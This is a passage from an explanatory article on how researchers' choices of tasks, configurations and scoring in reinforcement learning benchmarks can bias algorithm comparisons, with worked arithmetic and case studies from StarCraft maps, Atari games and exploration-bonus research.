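# Researcher bias and fair comparison in configurable reinforcement learning benchmarks

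## What can a researcher choose in a configurable benchmark, and why does it matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared collections of simulated tasks, such as playing Atari 2600 games or making a robot walk. Many benchmarks are configurable. The experimenter chooses which tasks to run, how big a maze is or how strong gravity is, how long an attempt lasts, which software version to install, how to score the outcome, and how much effort to spend tuning each algorithm. Each choice can favor one algorithm over another, and the person choosing has often invented one of the algorithms being compared.

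Readers use these comparisons to pick an algorithm for their own problem or to judge which line of research deserves more work. A ranking whose order depends on the set-up misleads them. Larger experiments have not solved this problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded data and found that tuning often changed the ranking and that different selections of datasets supported conflicting conclusions.

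### The parts of an experiment

The agent interacts with a second program, the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the environment gives the agent a state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. One run from start to end is an episode. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A task, such as one Atari game, is an environment with a goal and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

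The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives it five components, which a maze illustrates:

- a set of states, *X*: every position the agent can occupy;
- a set of actions, *A*: up, down, left and right;
- a distribution over start states, *ρ₀*: where an episode may begin;
- a reward function, *R(x, a)*: for instance 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for any other;
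- a transition function, *P(x, a)(x′)*: the probability that action *a* in state *x* leads to state *x′*.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as a small area of a maze. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and a good agent may need memory.

The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, *r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T*. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version, *r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*, where a factor *γ* below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Castro points out that researchers report the undiscounted sum on Atari, so the reported score is not quite the quantity the agent was learning to maximise.

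Changing a task parameter changes one or more of the five components, so each configuration (the full set of values that defines a task) is its own decision process. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built on this idea. It treats a task family as a collection of decision processes that share their states and actions but may differ in transitions and rewards. Users can set 131 parameters, including gravity, friction and the length of a pole that a cart must balance. About 98% of these parameters alter the transitions, and 5% alter the reward.

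An agent does not know at first which actions earn reward and must explore to find out, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes. A training run is one agent learning from scratch for a set number of steps. The agent's initial values, some of its moves and often the environment are random. A number called the seed starts the random generator, and runs with different seeds give different results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and a single run to one rat in the maze, which is too little evidence to judge the subspecies. The researcher chooses these settings, called hyperparameters, before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. A baseline is the existing algorithm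 that a new one has to beat.

### From a choice of tasks to a printed table

A paper that introduces an algorithm usually reports its results in a table with a column for each algorithm, a row for each task and an average at the bottom. The researcher follows roughly these steps to fill it in.

1. Choose the tasks: which benchmark, which games or maps within it, how many, and which to leave out as too easy, too hard or too slow.
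2. Fix each task's configuration: its parameters, reward version, episode length and software version, plus any wrappers, which are pieces of code between agent and environment that change observations, actions, rewards or episode endings.
3. Pick the baselines, and an implementation of each.
4. Tune the hyperparameters: which ones, over what ranges, with how many attempts, on which tasks.
5. Set the length of training and the number of seeds, and decide what to do with runs that crash or diverge.
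6. Score the runs, either on the rewards an agent collects while learning or in separate test episodes afterwards.
7. Put the scores on a common scale, average them, and decide which results go in the main table and which in an appendix.

Patterson and colleagues open their guide with a similar list of questions, and warn that the answers can make a result anything from "insightful to down-right misleading". Some choices are easy to overlook because the task's name doesn't indicate them. Castro lists options that change Atari Breakout, for example: how many frames the console repeats each action for, whether the agent may use all 18 joystick events or only those the game responds to, whether a wrapper clips every reward to between −1 and 1 (so that 1,000 points look the same as one), and whether losing a life ends the episode. Castro trained DQN, the 2015 algorithm that made deep reinforcement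 learning famous, under several of these settings and found large differences in its scores.

An openly configurable task gives researchers even more freedom. Benjamins and colleagues noticed that several groups had tested generalisation on the pole-balancing task by varying the pole's length, but that each group had used different lengths. That difference alone makes the groups' results hard to compare.

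### A grid world with 1,024 configurations

A configurable benchmark can give a researcher many configurations to choose from. In a hypothetical benchmark, an agent must get from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner. Five parameters with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations, of which a paper might report six.

| Parameter | Values on offer | Configuration A | Configuration B |
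|---|---|---|---|
| Grid size (cells a side) | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Obstacle density | 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 0% | 10% |
| View range | 1, 3 or 7 cells, whole grid | whole grid | 1 cell |
| Reward for | each step of progress; every tenth step of progress; halfway point and goal; goal only | each step of progress | goal only |
| Episode length (steps) | 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

Suppose a researcher compares two agents. The greedy agent nearly always takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and breaks ties at random. The exploring agent adds a bonus to actions that lead to cells it has rarely visited.

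In configuration A, the goal is 14 moves away and every correct move earns an immediate reward. The greedy agent finds the route within a few episodes. The exploring agent spends its early episodes visiting all 64 cells because the bonus draws it off the path. Both eventually learn the route, so they would tie in a table of final returns, but the greedy agent would rank higher in a table of average return during training.

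Configuration B reverses this. Until the greedy agent first reaches the goal, all its estimates are zero, so every action ties and it moves at random. A random walk of 1,000 steps typically ends about √1,000 ≈ 32 cells from where it began, but the goal is 89 cells away in a straight line. The greedy agent can therefore go thousands of episodes without a reward. The exploring agent's bonus keeps leading it to new cells until it reaches the goal, and it can then start learning from the reward.

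A referee would accept either configuration, because A is a clean test of learning speed and B resembles problems in which success is rare. Yet a paper that used six configurations near B would report a clear win for exploration, while a paper that used six near A would report that exploration wastes steps. There are about 1.6 quadrillion ways to choose six configurations from the 1,024.

A researcher has to exclude some configurations regardless of preference. On a grid of 32 or 64 cells a side, the shortest route takes 62 or 126 moves, so with 50-step episodes and a reward only at the goal, every agent scores zero. This rules out 32 configurations by logic alone. In similar configurations, the goal can be reached within the step limit, but neither agent reached it. The researcher has to decide whether these configurations are uninformative or are evidence that the new algorithm fails on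 hard problems, usually after seeing the scores.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists named this problem before machine learning researchers took it up. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. Researchers seldom make all these decisions beforehand. They wrote that researchers usually search through the alternatives for one that "works", and that this is "not the by-product of malicious intent". It can happen whenever the right decision is ambiguous and the researcher wants a particular result.

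They simulated random data containing no effect and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses reported an effect at the usual standard, a 5% false-alarm rate. The analyses could use either of two outcome measures or their average, add ten observations per group if the first test found no effect, adjust for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-alarm rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, analysed it with legitimate methods, and got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

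Each of these freedoms has a counterpart in a benchmark study. Choosing between final and average return is like choosing between two outcome measures, adding seeds is like adding observations, and dropping a task is like dropping a condition. The 60.7% figure does not apply to benchmarks, because it comes from a particular statistical test on small samples, and many benchmark papers run no test at all.

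More direct evidence about comparisons of algorithms comes from medical statistics. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) took a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 datasets. They varied the group of datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the way of averaging, which gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 defensible combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four more came second. An honest researcher would not try all 288, so they also simulated one who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method. For 11 of the 13 methods, this search reached its best result within two adjustments. They present the study as one illustration and do not generalise its numbers, but it shows that ordinary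 choices can have a large effect on how a method ranks.

A researcher may reply that no search took place: there was one analysis, and it went into the paper. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answer this objection. Writing *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for all the decisions about how to process and analyse the data, they distinguish four procedures:

1. The researcher has a single possible test and applies it, *T(y)*.
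2. The researcher fixes the decisions in advance, *T(y; φ)*.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently, *T(y; φ(y))*.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is "fishing".

They argue that in the psychology papers they discuss, the data shaped the choice of a single analysis, *T(y; φ(y))*. They do not accuse anyone of fishing, and they regret that this term, and even "researcher degrees of freedom", became widespread, because such terms let honest people conclude that only others have the problem. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, adds that decisions about preparing the data matter as much as decisions about analysing it.

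Similarly, in the grid world, a researcher sees that both agents failed on most of the large grids, calls those configurations uninformative and drops them. If the exploring agent had succeeded there, the large grids would have become the paper's main result. The researcher made only one table, didn't search for a favourable set of configurations, and could defend every step. The table still favours the new algorithm, because the scores influenced which rows it contains.

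How much these choices matter depends on how noisy the results are and how easily researchers can try again. Gelman and Loken grant that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is precise. Reinforcement learning experiments often don't meet those conditions. Patterson and colleagues put averaging over three or five runs first in their list of common errors. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the risk is greatest where another attempt takes little effort and many set-ups are defensible, and that ordinary machine learning benchmarks are safer because fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the choices. A configurable benchmark loses much of that protection. The computation needed for training still limits repeated attempts on Atari, where an agent may need 200 million frames, but hardly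 limits them on a small grid world.

### How a favourable selection comes about

The six grid worlds in a paper might all suit the new algorithm for any of four different reasons, only one of which involves misconduct.

Deliberate cherry-picking means running many configurations, knowing that most of them contradict the claim, and reporting only those that don't. Nießl and colleagues are convinced that very few researchers intend to cheat, and nothing in the benchmark literature requires assuming otherwise.

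Unconscious selection is probably far more common than deliberate selection. Patterson and colleagues call its source the designer's curse. The inventor of an algorithm has spent months tuning it, finding environments where it does well and discarding others, while the baselines have had far less attention. Researchers can also gradually adapt an environment to suit an algorithm. In Patterson and colleagues' example, someone finds that DQN does badly at swinging up a pendulum, and adds random start positions and a limit on episode length to make learning feasible. These changes make the task easier for algorithms like DQN, so anyone who later tests a different kind of algorithm on it unintentionally gives DQN an advantage.

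Researchers also inherit some settings by convention, without choosing them. The standard version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, stood for over 20 years before the software library Gym cut episodes off at 200 steps. According to Patterson and colleagues, Gym did this to improve the performance of neural network learners, and they consider 10,000 steps a more reasonable minimum. People who install the library get the 200-step limit whether or not they know its history. Defaults can also differ between libraries. Castro found that losing a life in an Atari game ends the episode by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium. Even careful researchers who keep the defaults can therefore run different tasks under the same name.

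Finally, the research question may justify the selection. If the claim is that a bonus for new cells helps when rewards are rare, then configurations with a reward only at the goal are the right ones to run, and configuration A is irrelevant. Researchers build small diagnostic environments for this purpose. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) state in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* that the research question should motivate the choice of benchmark, not the performance of one's own method. The selection becomes a problem when the claim extends beyond the configurations tested. Patterson and colleagues describe a line of work on Atari that concentrated on a few games in which rewards are hard to find. This focus hid the fact that, across the whole suite, simple agents that make an occasional random move did better than agents with a bonus for rarely seen states,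 as Taïga and colleagues showed in 2020.

A reader who has only the finished table cannot tell these explanations apart, because the six rows look the same in every case. Nießl and colleagues observe that readers of a published benchmark study cannot check when the researchers made their choices. This is why there is interest in pre-registration, a public and dated commitment to tasks and analysis before the results exist.

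### Fair comparison, reproducibility and replication

A comparison is fair when its outcome does not depend on choices made by someone with a stake in it. One approach is to have people without a stake run the comparison. Nießl and colleagues describe a neutral study as one by researchers who know all the methods equally well and design the work rationally, but they admit that outsiders can only partly check neutrality and that bias can enter unnoticed even then. Another approach is to fix the choices early or leave them to others. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing a new algorithm on environments where the baseline's inventors showed that the baseline does well, since they had a strong incentive to tune it properly.

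Equal treatment is part of fairness, and Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to standardise tuning decisions across all methods, including baselines. But a comparison between two agents with identical tuning budgets can still be unfair if one agent's inventor picked the six grid worlds used to test both. Patterson and colleagues doubt that any procedure gives a perfectly fair experiment. When equal treatment isn't possible, they propose deliberately handicapping one's own algorithm, for example with a smaller neural network. If it still wins, its true advantage is likely to be at least as large as the measured one.

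Fairness also differs from repeatability, and "reproducible" has several meanings. Eimer and colleagues distinguish three levels. Methods reproducibility means that the same code gives the same outcome every time. Results reproducibility means that a new implementation of the same method gives comparable results. Inferential reproducibility means that a different experimental set-up leads to the same finding. Below, reproducing a result means repeating it with the original code and configuration, and replicating it means finding it again under new conditions, such as a fresh implementation, other seeds or other tasks.

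Results from a lopsided selection of tasks can still be reproduced exactly. Anyone who runs the grid-world code on the six reported configurations with the original seeds should get the original table, however those six were chosen. A second team could test whether the exploring agent's lead extends beyond the six by drawing configurations at random from the other 1,018.

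## How much does the choice of tasks change which algorithm wins?

Suppose two algorithms, A and B, perform equally well on average over a wide range of tasks, though A does better on some and B on others. Let *d* be A's score minus B's on one task, and suppose that *d* is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A benchmark has 14 tasks, a paper has room for six, and A's inventor picks the six. How large a lead can the inventor report even though A is no better overall?

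### The arithmetic of picking six tasks from fourteen

There are 14! / (6! × 8!) = 3,003 ways to choose six tasks from 14. The choice that most favors A is the six tasks with the largest *d*. According to statistical tables, the six largest values in a sample of 14 are on average 1.70σ, 1.21σ, 0.90σ, 0.66σ, 0.46σ and 0.27σ, and their mean is 0.87σ.

Picking six tasks at random would give A a mean lead of zero on average, with a standard error of σ/√6 ≈ 0.41σ. A's lead on the selected tasks is about twice that standard error, which is enough to pass for a real difference. The lead looks even more reliable to readers, who can estimate the standard error only from the six reported tasks. Selection has made the results on those tasks unusually similar, so the estimate is near 0.24σ. On the eight tasks left out, A trails by 0.65σ on average.

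A's inventor can often choose tasks so that A wins every row of the results table, not just the average. This is possible if A wins at least six of the 14 tasks outright, which has a 79% chance of happening. There is a 58% chance that the inventors of A and B could each publish such a table from the same data.

If a researcher drops only A's two worst tasks and reports the other 12, A's expected lead falls to 0.24σ. The lead grows when there are more tasks to choose from. Reporting A's best six of 60 tasks, roughly the number of Atari games in common use, gives an expected lead of 1.7σ. Reporting its best six of the 1,024 grid worlds described earlier would give 2.8σ if the configurations were independent, but neighboring configurations resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower.

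### Why extra seeds do not remove the gap

Running more seeds, the usual remedy for an unreliable result, reduces the noise in each task's score but does not change the real differences between tasks. If an algorithm's score has a standard deviation of *s* across runs, and each algorithm gets *n* runs per task, the measured differences have a standard deviation of √(σ² + 2*s*²/*n*). The expected lead on the best six of 14 tasks is 0.87 times this standard deviation.

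| Runs per algorithm on each task | Selected lead if tasks really differ (σ = *s*) | Selected lead if tasks do not differ (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02*s* | 0.55*s* |
| 20 | 0.91*s* | 0.27*s* |
| 100 | 0.87*s* | 0.12*s* |
| Unlimited | 0.87*s* | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the lead comes only from luck, so it shrinks with more runs. In the middle column, A really is better at the six chosen tasks, so the lead settles at 0.87σ. More runs also make the selected result easier to repeat. A second team that repeated the same six tasks with fresh seeds would expect a lead of 0.73σ if the inventor had used five runs, and 0.86σ if the inventor had used 100.

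Luck still matters when a researcher looks at results many times. When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm once in 20 looks on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent looks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Subsets of the same 14 tasks overlap, so 3,003 subsets amount to far fewer than 3,003 independent looks, but even 20 would make a false alarm likely. Patterson and colleagues describe the simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 looks, each test would have to pass at 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm would return to about 5%. The correction depends on the number of looks, so it changes nothing for a researcher who follows a forking path and takes only one.

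In most real comparisons, one algorithm is better on average. If A leads B by μ, B's inventor can still expect to find six tasks on which B leads by 0.87σ − μ, where σ is the spread between tasks. With μ = 0.5σ, B comes out ahead by 0.37σ, although a random draw of six tasks would put B first only about 11% of the time. The effect of task choice therefore depends on the size of the lead relative to σ. Choosing six of the 14 tasks can shrink a lead well above σ but will rarely reverse it. If the lead is a small fraction of σ, the person choosing the tasks can largely determine which algorithm wins.

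### Six StarCraft maps instead of fourteen

The clearest demonstration with real data comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act as a team. The field's most popular benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against an enemy group. It has 23 maps with different numbers and types of units, and researchers had not agreed on which ones to report.

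In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data published by the benchmark's creators, which covered four algorithms on 14 maps with five runs each. In IQL, every agent learns on its own. VDN adds up the agents' separate estimates of how good their actions are, and QMIX combines those estimates with a small neural network. COMA trains the agents with a shared critic that estimates how much each one contributed.

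On all 14 maps, the re-analysis supported the creators' original conclusion that QMIX was the best of the four algorithms in both performance and learning speed. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only six maps: two easy, two medium and two hard. They said this spread was common in the literature and six was a reasonable number by the standards of earlier papers. In the existing training runs on those six maps, VDN and QMIX performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. A researcher proposing either algorithm could therefore have chosen the set of maps that made it look better.

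Requiring a balanced spread of difficulty is a weak safeguard against selective reporting. Suppose 14 tasks divide into five easy, four medium and five hard ones, and A's inventor must report two from each level. The inventor can still choose from 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 sets. The best of them gives A an expected lead of 0.77σ, compared with 0.87σ if the inventor could pick any six tasks. The requirement makes the selection look principled but removes only about a tenth of the advantage.

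Gorsane and colleagues chose their subset to show that the choice of maps can change the conclusion, so their re-analysis doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. With five runs per map, some of the difference between maps will also be noise. But researchers often have the opportunity to choose maps selectively. Half of the maps in the papers they surveyed were used in only one or two of them, mostly without a stated reason.

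### DQN and Rainbow on different Atari games

The choice of Atari games can dramatically change how DQN ranks against Rainbow, a 2018 algorithm that combines DQN with several later improvements and that researchers generally treat as stronger. Castro found this in 2025 by comparing the two on several subsets of games, with five seeds per game. For each subset, Castro rescaled the scores against those of a human player and took the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of all scores.

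Castro also gave each average a 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling the runs within each game. These intervals account for variation between seeds but not for the researcher's choice of games. Two papers that used different games could therefore report opposite rankings, each with narrow intervals, without a statistical error in either.

Castro counts it as a strength that professional designers made the Atari games to entertain people, not to test learning algorithms. Researchers who build their own environments can build in their own preferences. Using existing games protects against this, but researchers can still introduce bias when they choose which games to include. Castro attributes the use of subsets mainly to the cost of running the full suite, and notes that the subsets in published work vary a lot.

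Castro advises relying less on averages and examining results game by game. This means checking which games show a gain, whether they have something in common, and whether earlier papers found gains on the same ones. For DQN and Rainbow, these checks would explain more about why the ranking changes than any single average could. They would also help readers whose own problem resembles some of the games more than others.

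### How often does the winner change?

A reversal on one subset of tasks could be a rare accident, and checking many subsets shows whether it is. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on every possible combination of the eight language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. Across the 70 ways to choose four tasks, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with each other on the order of the top three.

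With so many models, several will be nearly tied, so their order can change easily. Only six of the 55 models came first, so the choice of tasks strongly influenced the result without making it arbitrary. Dehghani and colleagues add that researchers in language processing mostly share fixed benchmarks, while those in reinforcement learning have more freedom to choose their tasks. They call using that freedom "rigging the lottery", though they think researchers may do it inadvertently.

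Omi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the largest recent comparison within reinforcement learning, which tested ten algorithms on 114 datasets from robotics, navigation and Atari games. No algorithm dominated. The strongest often had similar overall averages, but the best algorithm varied substantially between environments. In the terms used above, μ was small and σ was large, which is when task selection matters most. Rankings conflicted sharply even between subsets as large as the field's established test suites. Omi and colleagues tuned the algorithms extensively on each dataset, so poorly tuned baselines are unlikely to explain these results.

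The choice of tasks can also change rankings when researchers don't favor any algorithm. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looks for small sets of tasks that preserve the ranking from a full benchmark, to save money. It measures agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most selection methods reached about 0.99 in their best case but did far worse on some benchmarks. Tasks of medium difficulty worked best, with average correlations above 0.85. The hardest tasks worked worst, at 0.638, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. The paper concludes that choosing which tasks to exclude matters more than choosing which to include. Earlier research on exploration in Atari games had instead concentrated on the hardest games.

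### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

A whole line of research has studied agents like the exploring agent in the grid world. Such an agent learns from a combined reward, *r* = *r*ₑₓₜ + β·*r*ᵢₙₜ, where *r*ₑₓₜ is the game's own reward, *r*ᵢₙₜ is a bonus for reaching something new, and β sets the weight of the bonus. Designers have measured novelty in several ways. Pseudo-count methods estimate *N*, the number of times the agent has seen a screen like the current one, and add a bonus of 1/√*N*. Random network distillation (RND) trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and adds a bonus when the prediction is poor, as it tends to be on unfamiliar screens. The simple alternative is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action it rates highest except on a small fraction ε of moves, which it makes at random.

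Early papers on bonuses tested them on games where exploration was the obvious difficulty. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) used 14 Atari games that were especially challenging for earlier methods or on which human experts still beat them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) picked five games out of 60 for one experiment, calling them "hard" because ε-greedy explored them inefficiently. The most dramatic gains came on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. The paper presented this success as a strong sign that pseudo-counts were useful for exploration.

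After this work, researchers customarily tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them on the other games in a group of seven with rare rewards. They had also combined their bonuses with different learning algorithms and different amounts of training, so nobody could tell what the bonus itself had contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) attached each bonus to the same Rainbow agent, trained it for 200 million frames and averaged five runs. They still tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, but tested them on all 60 games.

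Their final scores on the seven games with rare rewards include the following. CTS is one of the two pseudo-count methods they tried. NoisyNets adds adjustable noise to the agent's neural network instead of giving a bonus.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
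| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −15.7 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the two exploration bonuses raised the score more than sixfold. On the other six games they brought no clear gain, and on Gravitar ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin. Freeway and Pitfall! hardly separate the methods, since every agent does about equally well on Freeway and scores roughly zero on Pitfall!. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), had already found that the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy on five of six hard exploration games.

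Across all 60 games, RND finished above ε-greedy on 25, below it on 34 and tied with it on one. CTS finished above ε-greedy on only 18. NoisyNets, which the three best bonuses had easily beaten on Montezuma's Revenge, finished above ε-greedy on 44. Taïga and colleagues report that performance on Montezuma's Revenge, the field's favorite game, was anticorrelated with performance across the wider suite, so ranking the methods on that game would have put them in mostly the wrong order for Atari as a whole.

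From the same scores, a selective author could have built a six-game table in which either RND or ε-greedy wins every row. There are 177,100 ways to choose six games from the 25 that RND won, and about 1.3 million ways to choose six from the 34 that ε-greedy won. Many of these wins are tiny (98.4 against 98.2 on Boxing, for example) and could easily flip with other seeds, but a table that prints the winner in bold marks tiny and large wins the same way.

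To test whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had hurt the bonuses' performance on other games, Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and CTS on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores rose on those five games, with CTS's advantage over ε-greedy on Seaquest growing from 120% to 140%, but the conclusions for other games did not change. When they extended training from 200 million frames to a billion, only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge, and none of the methods benefited on the hard games in general.

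This result may not apply to exploration bonuses in general, for two reasons. First, Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus from RND, to isolate its effect, and left out other techniques that RND's inventors had found critical to its final performance. Second, they suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus redundant. Rainbow stores past moves and replays the informative ones more often, so an agent that happens to find a rare reward can already learn a lot from it. Bonuses may well help a weaker learner more.

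That second possibility also shows how a reasonable selection of games can go out of date. Researchers had classed the seven games as hard for exploration because DQN with ε-greedy scored badly on them. By the time of the study, Rainbow with the same ε-greedy rule did much better on several of them. The label depended on the learner as well as the game, but later papers treated it as a property of the game alone.

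### When a researcher may choose tasks on purpose

Patterson and colleagues argue that the right number of environments depends on the research question, and that "it is not better to run on more environments than less environments." Before adding an environment, a researcher should be able to say what it would test.

Their main argument concerns diagnostic environments, which isolate the one problem an algorithm is meant to solve. A classic example is Baird's counterexample from 1995, a task with only seven states. It shows that temporal-difference learning, a basic method for estimating future reward, can diverge when the agent learns about one way of behaving from data produced by another. Experimenters should be quite sure of the outcome of a diagnostic experiment in advance, so any surprise is informative. For example, Emphatic TD, a later method, should in theory converge on Baird's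 task, but its estimates vary so much that it converges very poorly without careful tuning. Researchers would probably never have discovered this problem from an average score over 60 Atari games.

Patterson and colleagues also doubt that testing on many tasks shows as much as researchers want it to. Good results in several environments show that an effect isn't peculiar to one of them, but they don't explain the effect or guarantee it elsewhere. A broad comparison also needs a great deal of computation, which researchers writing a paper about one new idea may not have. For such a paper, Patterson and colleagues prefer a clear demonstration of where the idea helps and why, and acceptable results on familiar benchmarks to show that nothing is obviously broken.

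Cherry-picking is still a mistake, and the same guide lists it among the field's common errors. In its example, a researcher states no hypothesis and keeps rerunning the experiment, possibly on different environments each time, until the new algorithm wins. The resulting paper might contain a single small environment, just like a paper built around a diagnostic one. The two papers differ in how the researcher chose the environment and in what the paper claims.

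To select tasks legitimately, researchers should first state a property that determines which tasks are included. "Every Atari game in which rewards are rare" works if the paper defines "rare", because anyone could apply the rule and get the same list. A rule such as "two easy maps, two medium and two hard" still leaves researchers to choose among hundreds of possible lists.

The rule should also not depend on the scores of the algorithms being compared, including the baseline's. This is easy to overlook because it seems natural to choose tasks on which existing methods do badly. Suppose again that A and B are equally good overall, and that their strengths on different tasks are independent. If A's inventor picks the six of 14 tasks on which B does worst, without looking at A's scores, A's expected lead is still 0.61σ. The 2015 paper on exploration bonuses chose its games partly this way.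 That is reasonable for showing that a bonus can fix known failures, and the paper reported that bonuses lowered the score on Q*bert. But results on those 14 games could not show that bonuses improve learning on Atari in general.

Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to say beforehand what they expect to see, for example that the new algorithm will need fewer steps to reach its first reward, and to report bad results along with good ones. A prediction about a property of the tasks is useful because it can be proved wrong both on games that have the property and on games that lack it. If a bonus helps when rewards are rare, it should help on other games with rare rewards, and its advantage should shrink where rewards are plentiful.

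Taïga and colleagues' results allow that check. Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible game to start with, and the bonuses produced a large gain there. But they did not produce similar gains on the six other games with rare rewards, where the stated property would lead us to expect them. So even if we set the other 53 games aside, as a defender of deliberate selection might want, the results for these agents support a claim about Montezuma's Revenge but not the general claim about rare rewards.

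Sometimes the question concerns a whole benchmark, but the researcher has only enough computing power to run part of it. Patterson and colleagues argue that a shortage of computing power does not excuse an incomplete experiment, and that the researcher should design a different one that can be completed with the computing power available. One option is to test a random sample of tasks. Six maps drawn at random from the 14 estimate the result on all 14 with a standard error of σ√(1/6 − 1/14) ≈ 0.31σ. This is smaller than the 0.41σ for six tasks from an unlimited supply, because the six already make up much of the benchmark. The researcher can report that uncertainty and cannot pick maps that favor either algorithm.

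## Does a result at one setting of a task hold at its other settings?

Even researchers who report every task in a benchmark usually run each one at a single setting, such as one pendulum mass or one kind of floor for a walking robot. An algorithm that wins at that setting may lose on a heavier pendulum or a rougher floor. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem task underspecification. A name like "traffic signal control" covers a large family of instances, each with its own lanes, turns and traffic volume, but a typical paper tests only one or a few. They found that researchers usually choose an instance more or less arbitrarily, because it seems typical, or because it is simple to model.

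A researcher can test a task family in two ways. One is to train the algorithm afresh on each instance, which makes sense when an engineer can build a separate controller for each road junction. The other is to train a single agent and test it on many instances, which makes sense for a robot that will meet terrain it has never seen. Jayawardana and colleagues studied separate training. They define the overall performance of a method *R* as a weighted sum over all instances in the family:

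*E*(*R*) = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*s*ₘ

Here *sᵢ* is the method's normalised score on instance *i*, and *pᵢ* is the importance of that instance, for example how common it is. The weights *pᵢ* add up to 1, and the definition assumes they are known.

Suppose a traffic controller's score is its average delay divided by that of a simple baseline, so lower is better. If it scores 0.8 at quiet junctions, which make up 30% of a city's junctions, and 1.5 at the busy ones that make up the rest, its average score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.29. A paper that tested it at one quiet junction would report a 20% improvement on the baseline, though it is 29% worse on average across the city's junctions.

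### A quadcopter, a pendulum and a swimming robot

Jayawardana and colleagues began with three small control tasks and made five instances of each. In Quad, a simulated quadcopter flies through an obstacle course, and the instances differ in the lengths of the upper and lower obstacles. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright, and the pendulum's mass and length vary. In Swimmer, a three-link robot moves through a thick fluid, and the sizes of its segments vary. They checked that every instance could be solved.

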